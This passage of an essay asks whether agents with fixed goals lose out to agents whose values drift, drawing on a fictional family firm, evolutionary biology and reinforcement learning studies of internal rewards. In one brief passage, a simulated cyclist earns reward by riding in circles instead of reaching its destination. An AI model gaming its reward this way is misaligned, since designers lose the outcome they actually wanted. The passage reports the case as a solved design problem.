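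Under the model's assumptions, competition does not change how much honesty costs a firm. Competition makes customers easier to lose because they can go elsewhere, but it also lowers the profit on each sale, so losing a customer costs less. These two effects cancel exactly. This result requires that firms be free to change their prices and that they care about the harm they do in proportion to how much they sell. The cost of behaving well must also be proportional to sales.

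The result doesn't hold when prices can't fall far enough. The Marshes make £2 on each seat when a dishonest firm makes £12. If competition cuts the dishonest firm's profit to £8, the Marshes lose £2 on each one and must lie or close. Dewatripont and Tirole find that very ethical firms and non-profits may come to behave like their less ethical rivals unless something protects them from competition.

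Even before that point, the Marshes can stay honest for decades while losing influence the whole time, because a firm that makes £2 a seat has much less to invest than one that makes £12. The model doesn't show this because it covers how firms behave but not how fast they grow.

Customers may also reward honesty, but only if they can recognise it. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) change the model so that customers see only how ethical an industry is on average. If ten firms make seats, an honest firm pays the full cost of its honesty but gets only a tenth of the reward it would get if customers could see it separately. Adding competitors therefore makes firms less ethical, although each firm's own dislike of lying still has its full effect. If customers prefer unethical firms, as a corrupt official might, adding competitors makes firms more ethical, because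 each gains less by being unethical.

The Marshes might also get around their founder's rule. If the rule covers only what the family says, they could buy shares in the Pells' firm and earn the same return as the Pells, but not if the founder also objected to profiting from other people's lies. Two founders who both "forbade lying" may therefore have left their families with very different amounts of freedom.

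Bargaining can also reduce the loss. The Pells love growth but don't care about lying as such, so they might agree to quote honest dates in return for a guaranteed share of the contracts, provided this let them grow as fast as before. The deal would be worthwhile for the Marshes if they valued honest dates more than the contracts they gave up. It is harder to bargain with an agent that wants exactly what everyone else wants to prevent.

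One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested that everyone else could then agree to prevent such agents from arising. Carlsmith thinks good futures may require something like this, but the idea frightens him. People with enough power to decide which values are allowed to exist could also impose tyranny or stop civilisation from learning anything new.

A disadvantaged agent may not need to prevent anything if it can protect what it already has. One commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. Attackers would have to send forces over enormous distances, so whoever arrived first might need only a small fraction of their resources to hold them off. But the commenter adds that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge an attack, and that an attacker might be able to trigger destructive chain reactions,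 such as exploding stars. Easy defence also wouldn't help an agent reach unclaimed resources before a faster rival.

### Being unable and being unwilling

We can tell whether an agent's goal forbids a strategy or only counts against it by imagining higher stakes. Suppose the Marshes will go out of business unless they lie once, and the Pells will then take over and lie to everyone for a century. A founder who wanted people to trust each other would probably tell his family to lie. A founder who held an absolute rule against lying would tell them to close the firm. They would know how to lie and what they would gain by it, but his rule would forbid the lie however large the gain.

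In an ordinary year, both families might refuse to lie, and an outsider would see no difference between them. The family that cares about trust can adapt but thinks it would lose too much by doing so. This isn't a mistake, since copying the Pells would give it more money but less of what it wanted the money for. Hanson makes a similar point in *On Evolved Values* with the example of someone who builds a useful bridge, which may help civilisation as a whole but put the builder's own descendants at a disadvantage. The builder could have competed harder but may still be glad to have built it.

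Conversely, an agent may match its rivals and still fail by its own standard. Wei Dai noticed that people used "strategy-stealing assumption" to mean either that an agent could gain as much influence as its rivals or that doing so would lead to an acceptable outcome. If the Marshes stop the dividend for thirty years, they can finish with as much money as the Pells, but many of the cousins the dividend was meant for will have died.

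If adapting well means serving one's own goals, an agent can adapt well while refusing strategies that would sacrifice too much of what it values. But the agents here are competing for influence, and by that measure both kinds of refusal count against a fixed-goal agent. Suppose the honest Marshes gradually stop caring about their founder's rule, start lying to the carmaker and finish with 574 instead of 432. Drift has made them more influential, though the founder would still have preferred 432. They could not have reached 574 by changing only their strategy.

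## Does drift find strategies that a planning agent would miss?

A goal that permits every strategy doesn't help an agent much if the agent never finds the winning one. The Marshes can copy a good strategy from the Pells only after somebody has discovered it. Evolution produced wings and eyes without planning them, so a large group of firms whose goals drift might also find strategies that a careful family would never consider.

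### Searching with and without a plan

Selection can improve firms as it improved the Polynesian boats, without anyone understanding what works. Suppose a county has a hundred workshops of equal size. Eighty keep their purpose and stay the same size. The managers of the other twenty drift into new purposes at random. Most random changes to a working business make it worse, so nineteen shrink by 10% a year. The other happens to find a purpose that makes it grow by 10% a year.

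| Year | Eighty unchanged firms | Nineteen unlucky firms | One lucky firm | Whole county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 89 |
| 25 | 80 | 1.4 | 10.8 | 92 |
| 46 | 80 | 0.1 | 80 | 160 |

For about thirty years, the county has less business than it started with. By year 46, the twenty drifting firms together are four times their original size, although nineteen of them have almost disappeared. Drift increases average firm size here, but a founder who tried it would have a 95% chance of losing almost all of their business.

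Now suppose the Marshes own twenty workshops and tell each manager to try a different way of working. All the profits still go to the family. Nineteen of the methods fail and one succeeds, as before. If the Marshes cannot judge the results, they can let each branch reinvest its earnings, and in year 46 they will have a firm of size 80, the same as the drifting firms. If they can identify the best method after five years and move every branch to it, they will have a firm of size 640 or so, provided the market is large enough.

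The drifting firms are unlikely to pool their results like this because they no longer agree on what counts as a good result. A manager who has come to love fine stitching may be content with a shrinking workshop, and he has no reason to hand his tools to the one firm that is growing. The Marshes judge all twenty branches by a single standard, so they can stop funding the ones that fail.

This assumes the Marshes have twenty workshops. A family with one workshop can run only a few trials at a time and has to learn the rest by watching its neighbours, which won't work if it can't see what makes the lucky firm grow. A planner may also test only the methods that look sensible. The Marshes could correct for this by choosing some trials at random, including methods the whole family thinks are foolish, but they would have to keep paying for trials they expect to fail.

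A change of purpose also alters many practices at once. A manager who loves growth will borrow, hire and choose sites differently, and these changes might work only in combination. A family that changed one practice at a time could try each and conclude that none helped.

### Twenty connections that must all be right

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme version of this problem. Each organism had a simple neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the roughly one million arrangements gave any advantage, so an organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none right.

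One gene controlled each connection. It could switch the connection on, switch it off, or leave it for the organism to set during its life. Organisms learned by trying random settings for the connections their genes left open, and stopped if they found the good arrangement. Their offspring inherited their genes but not what they had learned.

Evolution without learning never solved the problem, but populations that could learn solved it after producing far fewer than a million organisms. An organism with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all twenty right on each try. With fifteen fixed and five open, the chance is 1 in 32. Organisms born with more connections correctly fixed were therefore more likely to succeed within their lifetimes and leave more offspring. This let selection favour partial solutions that would have given no advantage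 without learning.

Learning also helped populations keep the solution. Without it, an organism born with all 20 genes right would have fewer than one equally good descendant on average, because mating with a genetically different organism would usually break up the combination.

This is evidence that flexibility helps, but not that it is enough on its own. An organism that left all 20 connections to learning would need about a million tries on average. The successful populations combined learning with genes that changed over generations. The Marshes could do something similar by giving each branch a different set of fixed rules, letting its manager experiment with everything else, and starting new branches with the rules of the branches that succeeded soonest.

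The organisms also had to recognise the good arrangement when they found it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must have come before learning could guide evolution. They suggest that some traits now genetic may once have been behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors. The criterion for success never changed in their simulation. A firm whose purpose changes halfway through a search might find a winning combination and discard it.

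However, Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that is unusually hard for evolution. If each correct connection had helped a little, selection could have accumulated the connections one by one without learning. They accept that biologists who think most natural problems can be solved in such small steps will find their effect of little interest.

### What does it cost to stay flexible?

Biologists have a more general theory of when flexibility helps. Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype (an organism's set of genes) to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. For example, some water fleas grow a long spine on their heads only if they detect chemicals from predators. A species can also adapt genetically, as selection makes some genotypes more common. If genotypes correspond to final goals and traits to strategies, the plastic water flea is like an agent with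 fixed goals, and a species that adapts genetically is like an agent whose values drift.

Biologists have a version of the standard reply. *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* (2022) notes that plasticity presumably has limits, because otherwise organisms would not need genetic evolution to cope with a changing environment.

In 1998, DeWitt, Sih and Wilson distinguished the limits of plasticity from its costs. An organism reaches a limit when it can't produce the best trait. *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the costs with two water fleas. One always grows a long spine, and the other grows one only when predators are near. When predators are present, both have the same spine and use resources to grow it. If the flexible flea still leaves fewer offspring, the difference is the cost of plasticity.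 It would have this cost even in a pond with no predators, because it would still have to maintain the machinery for detecting them.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large this cost can be before flexibility stops paying. Suppose the environment changes once every T generations. After each change, a drifting line is badly adapted for L generations, and its growth rate is lower by s until selection catches up. A flexible line adjusts immediately but has a growth rate that is always lower by c. Over a full cycle, the drifting line loses sL and the flexible line loses cT, so drift wins if:

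c > sL/T

If s is 20% and L is 20 generations, a flexible line that pays 1% does badly in a slowly changing world and well in a fast one:

| Generations between changes | Average loss of the drifting line | Loss of the flexible line | Result after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% | The drifting line is 400 times as large |
| 400 | 1% | 1% | The two are equal |
| 100 | 4% | 1% | The flexible line is 20 times as large |

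The averages don't show the risk that the drifting line will die out. Twenty generations of slower growth would leave it at about 2% of the size it would otherwise have had. If it would normally have held steady at a thousand members, it would be down to about 18, and a little bad luck could then wipe it out.

Biologists have had surprising trouble finding the cost c in real organisms. Murren and colleagues describe an earlier review of 536 tests, in which 262 pointed towards a cost, 262 towards a benefit, and 12 towards neither. We would expect roughly this result if plasticity had no effect. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral* (2026) reports no cost in thale cress, a small plant often used in genetics, whether the plants faced competition or received fertiliser. It also cites a review in which only 27 of 207 analyses of plants (13%) found a cost.

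Organisms can lose flexibility even when keeping it has almost no disadvantage. Some bacteria form tough spores when food runs short. In an experiment that Murren and colleagues describe, five populations of such bacteria went 6,000 generations without selection for this ability. All five lost it, but in four of them the researchers could detect no benefit from losing it. Mutations had apparently broken the ability, and selection had not removed them. Similarly, the Marshes didn't practise making saddles and can no longer make one. An agent that wants to stay flexible may therefore need to practise skills it isn't using.

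The costs may still be there. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* (2023) calls their absence an unsolved paradox and explains how unmeasured differences between organisms could hide them. For instance, a plant that is good at gathering resources might be both more flexible and more fertile. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XI* adds that researchers have mostly studied traits already known to be very plastic. We would expect those traits to have low costs, because high costs would have kept the plasticity from evolving. In the paper's simulations, even fairly low costs worked against plasticity.

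Murren and colleagues also think that learning and large brains may place a heavy burden on an organism, even if most plasticity does not. A planning agent is more like a large-brained animal than a plant that adjusts its leaves. The absence of such a burden in plants is therefore weak evidence that a firm can investigate new strategies cheaply.

### How fast and how predictably the world changes

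Flexibility also depends on useful information. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises the biologist David Stephens's 1991 argument that learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay regular within one. An animal can inherit the right behaviour if nothing ever changes, and experience can't help it choose what to do next if conditions are completely unpredictable.

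Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated what evolves under different combinations of speed and predictability. Each population had 5,000 animals that needed the right amount of insulation for the temperature. Temperatures rose and fell in cycles, and the animals received a cue before each change. The researchers varied the number of generations in a cycle and how well the cue predicted the temperature. Flexible animals paid 2% of the best possible payoff once, while developing, and another 1% whenever they adjusted their insulation later. After 50,000 generations, the populations had settled into distinct patterns:

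- When temperatures changed quickly and the cues were good, animals adjusted their insulation throughout their lives. In somewhat slower cycles, they adjusted it only while developing.
- When temperatures changed quickly and the cues were poor, animals ignored them. They either had insulation suited to the average temperature or developed heavy or light insulation at random. Biologists call this bet-hedging.
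- When temperatures changed slowly and the cues were poor, genes changed along with the climate, though with a delay. Biologists call this adaptive tracking, and it is the closest parallel to a drifting line that selection keeps up to date.

When the costs were doubled, flexibility evolved only with better cues. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (2022) describes a later model with similar costs, in which some form of plasticity consistently evolved when a cycle lasted less than 100 generations and predictability was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the illustration, these models show that inherited change can beat flexibility when the environment changes slowly. They also show that a flexible agent needs warning of coming changes, which the illustration assumed it had.

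*Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* (2022) describes an evolution experiment with slow temperature swings. Theory predicted adaptive tracking, but half the populations adapted to extreme heat and the rest to a milder temperature, which looked more like bet-hedging. The swings may have been too large for genetic change to keep up. If so, slow change may not be enough to favour drift when each change is large.

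Tracking also requires a population that can survive many failures. In the simulations in *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* (2021), species with many offspring could often cope through genetic change alone, unless the environment changed quickly. Species with few offspring, such as many birds and mammals, depended more on plasticity. A founder with a single firm is more like the species with few offspring. He can't rely on selection to find the right purpose, because the first serious mistake may end his only firm.

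A small change in predictability can also be disastrous. In one of Botero and colleagues' examples, when predictability fell from 0.3 to 0.2, populations that had relied on cues declined immediately, and most died out before the mutations they needed appeared. A planner that noticed the cues had become unreliable could stop using them at once.

Sometimes the best strategy is to change behaviour at random. In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) tracked 252 fruit flies for up to 30 days and found that each fly's preference for circling left or right wandered over hours and days. They call this "drift", but it is a drift in behaviour and need not involve any change in what the flies want.

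To see whether such wandering could be useful, they modelled a world with two states, in which animals survive only if their behaviour matches the current state. If the world has probability p of switching, the population grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members switch behaviour. Suppose p is 10%. If nobody switches, the first change kills everyone. If a fraction f switches, the average growth rate depends on:

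0.9 log(1 − f) + 0.1 log f

This is largest when f is 0.1. A more detailed model used real records of temperature, wind, humidity and other conditions, and 12% of these records favoured some random change during an animal's life.

An animal that cared only about its own survival would never switch in the two-state world, even if it understood the strategy, because staying put gives it a 90% chance of living and switching gives it 10%. A founder who wanted his line to last could tell one branch in ten, chosen by lot, to switch, without changing anyone's final goals.

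### Where genes and goals differ

The illustration compared a flexible line with one that adapts only through inherited change. A water flea can't decide to stop maintaining its predator sensors, but the Marshes can close their research department when the world is changing slowly. They can then keep each method until it fails, let their branches compete, and accept the same delay as a drifting line. Their loss from poor adaptation is therefore the smaller of c and sL/T. With the numbers in the table, they lose 0.4% in the slow world, the same as the drifting line, and 1% in the fast one, which is less than the drifting line loses. But they have to judge which world they are in, and this might be difficult for an agent with limited computation.

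Learned strategies are also much easier to pass on than learned traits. Hinton and Nowlan explain that an organism couldn't easily write what it had learned into its genes, even if biology allowed this. It would have to work backwards from the trait, through learning and development, to the genes that would produce it. A Marsh who discovers a better way to stitch can write it in the firm's handbook, and his successors can use it without inheriting a love of stitching.

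Values may also be too unstable for selection to work on them as it does on genes. The lucky firm in the county could keep growing by 10% a year because it kept its new purpose for 46 years. If firms with this purpose had a 10% chance of losing it each year as managers came and went, the amount of business run for that purpose would change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 a year on average, so it would shrink slightly. Selection on values works best if they change often enough to produce new ones but rarely enough to keep the good ones.

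### Is drift more useful at a frontier?

So a planner can copy blind search, but protecting its goal still takes extra work. The Marshes have to find loyal managers, while the Pells can hire whoever applies. This extra work may matter more in some environments than others.

Competition may favour less stable values near a frontier, though the proponent of this idea calls it pure speculation. The frontier could be physical, such as the edge of settled space, or conceptual, such as a new kind of processor design. Resources there are plentiful and mostly unclaimed, so agents that expand recklessly have more to gain. Far from any frontier, the supply is fixed, and the average agent can at most replace itself.

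Suppose it takes the Marshes a year to find a loyal manager. In an old market that grows by 2% a year, the delay leaves them with about 2% less than they could have had. In a new market where every firm doubles in size each year until no customers are left to win, it leaves them with half.

Unfamiliar conditions also make a successor's loyalty harder to check. A completely new design might promise large gains, but its makers may have no good way to predict what goals it will have. An agent that doesn't care whether its successor shares its goals can go ahead with such a design while one that insists on proof has to wait.

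Competition wouldn't favour complete indifference, though, because agents that produce similar successors will, other things being equal, have more descendants like themselves. The conjecture is that the best level of stability is intermediate and rises as the frontier closes. Its proponent thinks the future may contain enough new frontiers to keep that level below the maximum for a long time.

Nobody has measured any of this. The argument shows that checking takes time, which matters most when others are claiming resources quickly, but it doesn't show that drift finds better strategies. A fixed-goal agent can respond by checking less. If the Marshes could open either ten workshops with unchecked managers or five with loyal ones, they should skip the checks as long as more than half of the ten would stay loyal anyway and the others wouldn't do the family much harm. If seven of the ten stayed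 loyal, the Marshes would have two more loyal workshops than if they had checked. The Pells, who don't mind what their managers want, would count all ten as their own.

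## Do limited agents do better with goals other than the one they are judged by?

A fixed-goal agent may know exactly what it wants but be unable to work out how to get it. A Marsh foreman deciding whether to oil the machines tonight can't trace the effects through thirty years of accounts to cousins not yet born. He may serve them better if he hates to see a machine rust. His working goal, which guides his choices from moment to moment, would then differ from the founder's purpose, by which the family judges him.

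Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, have tested when an agent does better with a goal other than the one it is judged by. Economists have asked a similar question about people: if evolution favours those who leave many descendants, why do people want so many other things?

### One reward to guide and another to judge

A reinforcement learning agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. Researchers normally use the same total to judge how well the agent did. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used one measure to reward the agent and another to judge it. They were thinking of animals, whose evolutionary success depends on reproduction but whose choices depend on things like hunger and curiosity.

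Formally, the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are its internal rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. A judge ignores this sum, looks at the whole history h of the agent's life, and gives it a score F(h), such as the number of meals the agent ate. The optimal reward problem is to choose, from a set R of candidates, the internal reward function r that leads to the best average score:

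r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h) | the agent learns from r]

The agent never has to know F. In Singh and colleagues' version, F is evolutionary fitness, and E is the average over environments the agent might be born into. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, replaces evolution with an engineer and considers a single environment.

If R includes a reward for exactly what the judge counts, the best reward in R must do at least as well as that one. The inequality for fixed-goal agents holds for the same trivial reason. Finding out whether any other reward does better takes experiments.

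### Paying an agent to drink when only eating counts

Singh and colleagues simulated a world of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. During each life, food stays in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ from one life to the next. The agent's fitness rises by one each time it eats. Drinking doesn't raise fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

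The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards, which assigned different numbers to being hungry or not and thirsty or not. Over a life of 75,000 steps, many of these rewards led agents to eat more than the best reward for eating alone did. The most successful one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower for each step the agent is thirsty, which gives it a reason to drink even before it has learned that drinking helps it eat. Every reward that did better than the best one based on eating alone included some penalty for thirst. But the size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that agents spent far more time free of thirst and too little time eating.

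An agent that cares only about eating could eventually learn to drink. These agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience and finds the best behaviour given enough time in a stable world. But the benefit of a drink comes only after a walk to the food, and the agents' lives were too short to learn everything this way. The thirst penalty left them less to learn. Drinking helped in every version of this world, so the researchers could build the penalty into all the agents, though each agent still had to learn where the water was.

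In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agents' 20,000-step lives. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent slightly less whenever a box was half open, so the agents spent those 10,000 steps playing with empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

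While the boxes were empty, the play did not improve the agents' fitness. It helped later because the researchers had chosen the reward by testing it in lives where food eventually arrived. If the boxes had always stayed empty, the same curiosity would have wasted the agents' time.

### When the best reward reverses the ranking

Sorg's thesis has a stranger case. An agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, which are worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy to learn. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and it takes about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lives of different lengths:

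- In lives shorter than 12,000 steps, it gave the agent a little for eating worms and nothing for eating fish.
- In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it made worms very rewarding and fish very costly. The agent could have learned to fish, but it would have died before the effort paid off.
- In lives of 26,000 steps or more, it made fish very rewarding and worms very costly, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

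In the middle group, the agent that served the designer best had the opposite food preference to the designer's. Sorg also tested agents that shared the designer's ranking, adjusting their rewards to change how they explored but not which food they preferred. Even the best of these did not switch to fishing until lives were about 40,000 steps long.

The Marshes might face a similar problem when they send a manager abroad for two years. They would prefer a new factory to a well-run repair shop. But if learning to build a factory there takes five years, they may do best to send someone who loves repairs and finds factories dull.

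### A bird that can't plan far enough

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examines which limits make it useful for an agent to pursue a goal other than the one it is judged by. The paper uses a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

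In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It sometimes has to look 8 steps ahead to find a way to get a meal. A bird that looks only 3 steps ahead often finds no worm in any future it considers. All its options then seem equally good, so it chooses at random.

The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. If it last took the action c steps ago, the bonus is proportional to

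1 − 1/c

The bonus is zero for an action the bird took on the previous step, half its maximum for one it last took two steps ago, and 90% of its maximum for one it last took ten steps ago. A bird with this bonus explores the corridors systematically and soon gets close enough to a worm to plan the rest of the way. In some cases, the bonus helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

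A bird that looked 8 or more steps ahead gained nothing from a different reward, because it could already plan a route to every worm. A bird that didn't plan at all gained nothing either, because it acted at random whatever its reward was. The bonus helped only birds that planned fewer than 8 steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limits.

Sorg's thesis explains that an unlimited agent can't gain from a working goal that differs from the designer's, because it already behaves in the best possible way by the designer's standard. As agents become more capable, there is therefore less to gain from giving them a different goal. But the thesis also notes that the real world is too large for any agent to model or learn exactly, so real agents will usually have some limits.

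### Right goal, wrong map

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It also did not keep track of where it had looked since its last meal. These were the average numbers of worms that different agents ate per step:

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
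| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Also rewarded for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded, remembering where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that cared only about worms did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. Its score comes to fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues on the same experiment, explains that the bird's model of the world leads it to expect food where it has found food before, so it keeps going back there. But the next worm is in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it, so the bird can keep going back forever without finding anything.

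The bonus solved this by giving the bird less reward for returning to places it had just visited. In the best reward, the bonus had almost seven times the weight of eating. Someone who saw only this reward would probably conclude that the designer wanted the bird to explore and cared little about whether it ate worms.

The bonus also had to last for the bird's whole life. The worm kept moving and the bird kept no record of its search, so it needed to stay curious. A learning agent should usually finish exploring as quickly as possible.

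The right bonus depends on what the agent is bad at. In the third experiment, worms appeared in two corners, and the direct route between them led through a dark room two squares long. The bird could not tell these two squares apart, so its model predicted that it might go in at one end and come straight out at the other. A bird that cared only about worms kept entering the room and coming out on the same side.

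This time the researchers gave the bird a penalty for going where its predictions had recently been wrong. They also added a small reward for actions it had rarely tried, because a newborn bird predicts badly everywhere and might otherwise avoid everything. Sorg compares the penalty to anxiety. The penalty led the bird to take the long way round, and its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. The best possible score for a bird that avoids the dark room is 0.0903. A bird that could find its way through the room would probably do better, so the penalty helped the bird work around its limit without removing it.

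The researchers then moved the bird to a world with no dark room but with a large fan that blew it away from the worm. On the fan's square, 95% of its moves failed. The bird's model wrongly left out the effect of the worm's location on the bird's movements, and a bird that cared only about worms kept trying to push through. It scored 0.0335. With the reward from the Dark Room, the bird scored 0.0782, almost as much as the 0.0806 it scored with the best reward for the windy world.

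A working goal that makes up for a weakness can help in more than one world. But Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary result. In both worlds, the bird could also get all the food it needed without going near the confusing square. If the only worms had been inside the dark room, a strong enough dislike of the room could have starved the bird.

Sorg and colleagues also tested altered rewards on a standard task from other researchers. This partly addresses another objection, that such rewards might be expected to help in worlds that researchers designed to expose an agent's weaknesses. The agent has to swing a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line, and it is judged only by how many steps this takes. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail at which it could represent the arm's position, except the coarsest. From many starting points,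 changing the reward improved performance more than adding detail did.

### Could hints do the same job?

An engineer might try to leave the agent's goal alone and add hints. Sorg's thesis describes an earlier project in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a destination by rewarding it for riding in the right direction. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it earned points each time it headed towards the destination and lost none when it headed away.

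Computer scientists later worked out how to prevent this. In a method called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation a value, and the agent gains points when it moves to a higher-valued situation and loses points when it moves to a lower-valued one. A cyclist that rides in a circle therefore loses on the second half roughly what it gained on the first. These extra points can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run.

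Shaping gives a limited agent better hints, but sometimes the agent needs a different goal. Shaping doesn't help the bird with hidden food, whose problem is a false model of the world rather than slow learning. Given that model, the bird thinks the best way to get worms is to keep going back to an empty corridor, and a hint that leaves this as the best behaviour can't fix the problem for long. The bonus works because it permanently changes what the bird is trying to do.

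### Why evolution would make people like food

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) make a similar argument about human tastes in *Information, evolution and utility*. They ask why people enjoy eating and sex when only successful descendants count in evolution. In their model, an animal can accept or refuse an option such as a meal. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses, so it should accept whenever p is greater than q.

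The animal doesn't know p and q, only its own estimates of them. Suppose it values success at 1 and the act of eating at y. It will then eat whenever:

y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

An agent with perfect estimates should have no liking for food (y = 0), because that liking could only lead it to eat when it shouldn't. If its estimates are imperfect, a nonzero y will almost always do better.

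For example, suppose an animal that has never seen a famine thinks it has a 92% chance of success if it skips a meal, when the true figure is 80%. Eating would give it a 90% chance, so without any liking for food it would wrongly skip the meal. Any y above 0.02 corrects this mistake. But if a dangerous rival is guarding the next meal, eating gives only a 70% chance. The animal should skip this meal, and a y above 0.22 would make it eat. So, much like the thirst penalty, the liking for food has to be strong enough to correct the first choice but not so strong that it changes the second.

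Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can change an animal's tastes more easily than it can improve its beliefs. Mutation and selection can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in an understanding of vitamin A would be vastly harder. The animal can't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy offspring either, because that would take far too many births.

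A liking only has to make up for what the animal doesn't understand. If it enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship. The same reasoning may explain temptation. An animal can judge fairly reliably that today's hunt is too dangerous, but not that food will stay plentiful. So the animal should find it easier to talk itself out of a hunt than out of a meal in front of it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry.

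According to the abstract of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University, a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for people, while each person knows where the food is. If people are born wanting food and use what they know to find it, they can make the best choice even though nobody has both kinds of knowledge. A family firm could work the same way. The founder's descendants might teach every new manager to dislike debt, because three generations have seen what it does, and let each manager decide which customers to visit.

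### Expectations that move

People's satisfaction also depends on what they are used to and on what others have. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) explains this by treating happiness as a measuring tool for ranking possible actions. In its model, evolution favours happiness that depends on success relative to a benchmark, which moves as a person's opportunities change. Habits and comparisons with other people are special cases of this updating. Happiness rises and falls but keeps returning to its long-run average.

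A moving benchmark would help someone who can't feel small differences. Suppose a person can distinguish only ten levels of happiness. If those levels have to cover every income from 0 to 1,000, incomes of 50 and 54 will feel the same. If they cover only the range from 40 to 60, the two incomes are two levels apart, and the person has a reason to choose the better one. But the range has to move when the person's circumstances do, and an income that once felt wonderful will then feel ordinary.

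Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether such rewards help learning agents even without this limit on what they can feel. They gave simulated agents an internal reward with three parts:

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward that the judge counts, Q is the value that the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent cares about the reward itself, about beating its expectations, and about reaching its aspiration. The researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level in each type of world. These are the average scores by the judge's standard:

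| World | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food once it finds it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| The agent has to start from a random place after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The agents with an aspiration level had one extra setting for the researchers to tune. This gave them some advantage in the search, but probably not enough to double or triple their scores.

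Aspirations help because they make an agent dissatisfied with every place that has no food, so it moves on to places it hasn't tried. They help even more when the food moves. Suppose an agent receives 1 at each step for standing by the food, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. It learns to value that spot at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the food then disappears, the agent receives 0 per step and takes a long time to unlearn this high value. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives 0.05 per step by the food, so it values the spot at 5. When the food disappears, it receives −0.95 per step and soon leaves.

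The agent in this example adapts quickly because its working goal keeps it from favoring any one place too strongly. This result is the closest these experiments come to supporting the idea that agents with changeable goals adapt better to a changing world, but the agent's aspiration level never changes, and the judge counts food throughout.

The same rewards could also do harm. In a larger world where food was hard to find, an agent with only an aspiration level sometimes developed an aversion to food. Each meal sent it back to the start, which it had learned to give a low value because its rewards there had so often fallen short of its aspiration level. In one simplified run, an agent right next to the food learned to reach it in three steps instead of one. Adding expectations prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life.

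Dubey and colleagues also gave agents a choice of ten slot machines. When all ten paid almost the same, aspirations left the agents constantly dissatisfied and didn't improve their scores. When the payouts changed continuously, agents with a fixed aspiration level scored 30,880, while agents with no aspiration level scored 32,220. Agents whose aspiration level rose at every step scored highest, at 34,609, but they became less and less satisfied as their results improved.

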